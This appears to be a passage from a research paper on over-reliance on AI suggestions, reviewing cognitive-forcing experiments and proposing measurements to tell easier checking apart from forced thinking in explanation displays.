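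Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. One design made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, another showed it only after they had given their own answer, and a third showed it only if they asked.

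Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the same explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. The 30-second wait is the cleanest test because it changed only the timing. When people had to ask for the suggestion, some of the improvement could have come from people who never asked and so never saw the AI's mistakes.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether withholding part of the explanation would have the same effect. In its first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. In both, an AI suggested a solution and gave a full explanation, a partial one or none.

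Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The researchers present this as support for cognitive forcing, but it fits at least as well with the opposite view, that explanations work by making answers easier to check. On that view, a partial explanation should help more than none and less than a full one, which is what the studies found. Partial explanations would have to reduce over-reliance more than full ones to show that leaving something out makes people think.

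The result could depend on how hard the task is, which the researchers argue too few studies take into account. People can fill in the missing part of an explanation with little effort when the task is easy, but on a hard task they may be unable to work it out, and may then give up and accept the suggestion. The gap in performance between partial and full explanations should therefore be largest on hard tasks, with partial explanations doing worse.

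In the meal experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance the most. They found them harder to use and trusted them less. The designs mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. In the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand it.

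Questionnaires don't always detect the extra effort that cognitive forcing demands. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared forcing designs for AI-assisted writing and found no significant difference in workload (p = 0.39). The writing tasks differed a good deal, so a fair comparison of workload has to use the same tasks for every design.

### Telling easier checking from forced thinking

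Greying is supposed to make a prediction easier to check, while cognitive forcing makes people work harder. Both have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, which looks like a contradiction. It mostly disappears if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On that view, a person checks a prediction when

q × v > C(check) − C(accept)

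Here q is how likely they think the AI is to be wrong, v is how much they value avoiding a mistake, and the two Cs are the effort of checking and of accepting. Greying is meant to reduce the effort of checking. A 30-second wait increases the effort of accepting, and someone who has to wait anyway can use the time to think. Either change makes the right-hand side smaller. Checking is easier with a partial explanation than with none, but harder than with a full one, so whether a partial explanation helps or hinders depends on which of the two it is compared with.

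The difference matters a lot in practice, because a designer who wants to make checking easier should add information and one who wants to force people to think should remove it. Before separating the two mechanisms, an experiment has to rule out that people have simply become more or less willing to agree with the AI. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared the effects of explanations on correct and wrong advice. Explanations significantly raised agreement with correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. However, the difference between the two effects was not significant either (p = 0.387), so there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

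Total time doesn't separate the mechanisms well, because both should lead more people to check. Suppose 40% of readers check a prediction, taking 20 seconds each, and the rest accept it immediately. The average is 8 seconds. If greying gets 60% to check but cuts the time to 13 seconds, the average is still about 8 seconds. If forcing gets 60% to check and they still take 20 seconds, the average rises to 12 seconds. In the panel experiment, greying made no significant difference to total time. This result is compatible with easier checking but doesn't prove it.

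Other measurements would separate them better.

| Measurement | If greying makes checking easier | If less colour makes people think for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Mental demand | Falls | Rises |
| Benefit under a tight time limit | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Pay people would give up to keep the display | Some | None |
| Over-reliance when the relevant words are grey instead | Rises | Falls |

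An experiment could measure the time for each check by hiding the review until the participant clicks to open it. This would also show who looked at it. For the row on pay, researchers could adapt the method Vasconcelos and colleagues used to put a money value on explanations. Need for cognition would be less useful, because in the path and spelling studies people who scored high on it benefited more from explanations in general, and in the meal experiment they benefited more from forcing.

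The last row is probably the most informative and the easiest to test. A display would keep "this" and "to" in colour and grey out "crap" and "superb". This would make the highlights nearly useless for checking the prediction, but it would also remove the most persuasive ones. If over-reliance still fell, people would be benefiting from having fewer highlights to follow, and a designer wouldn't need a panel to find out which words are relevant.
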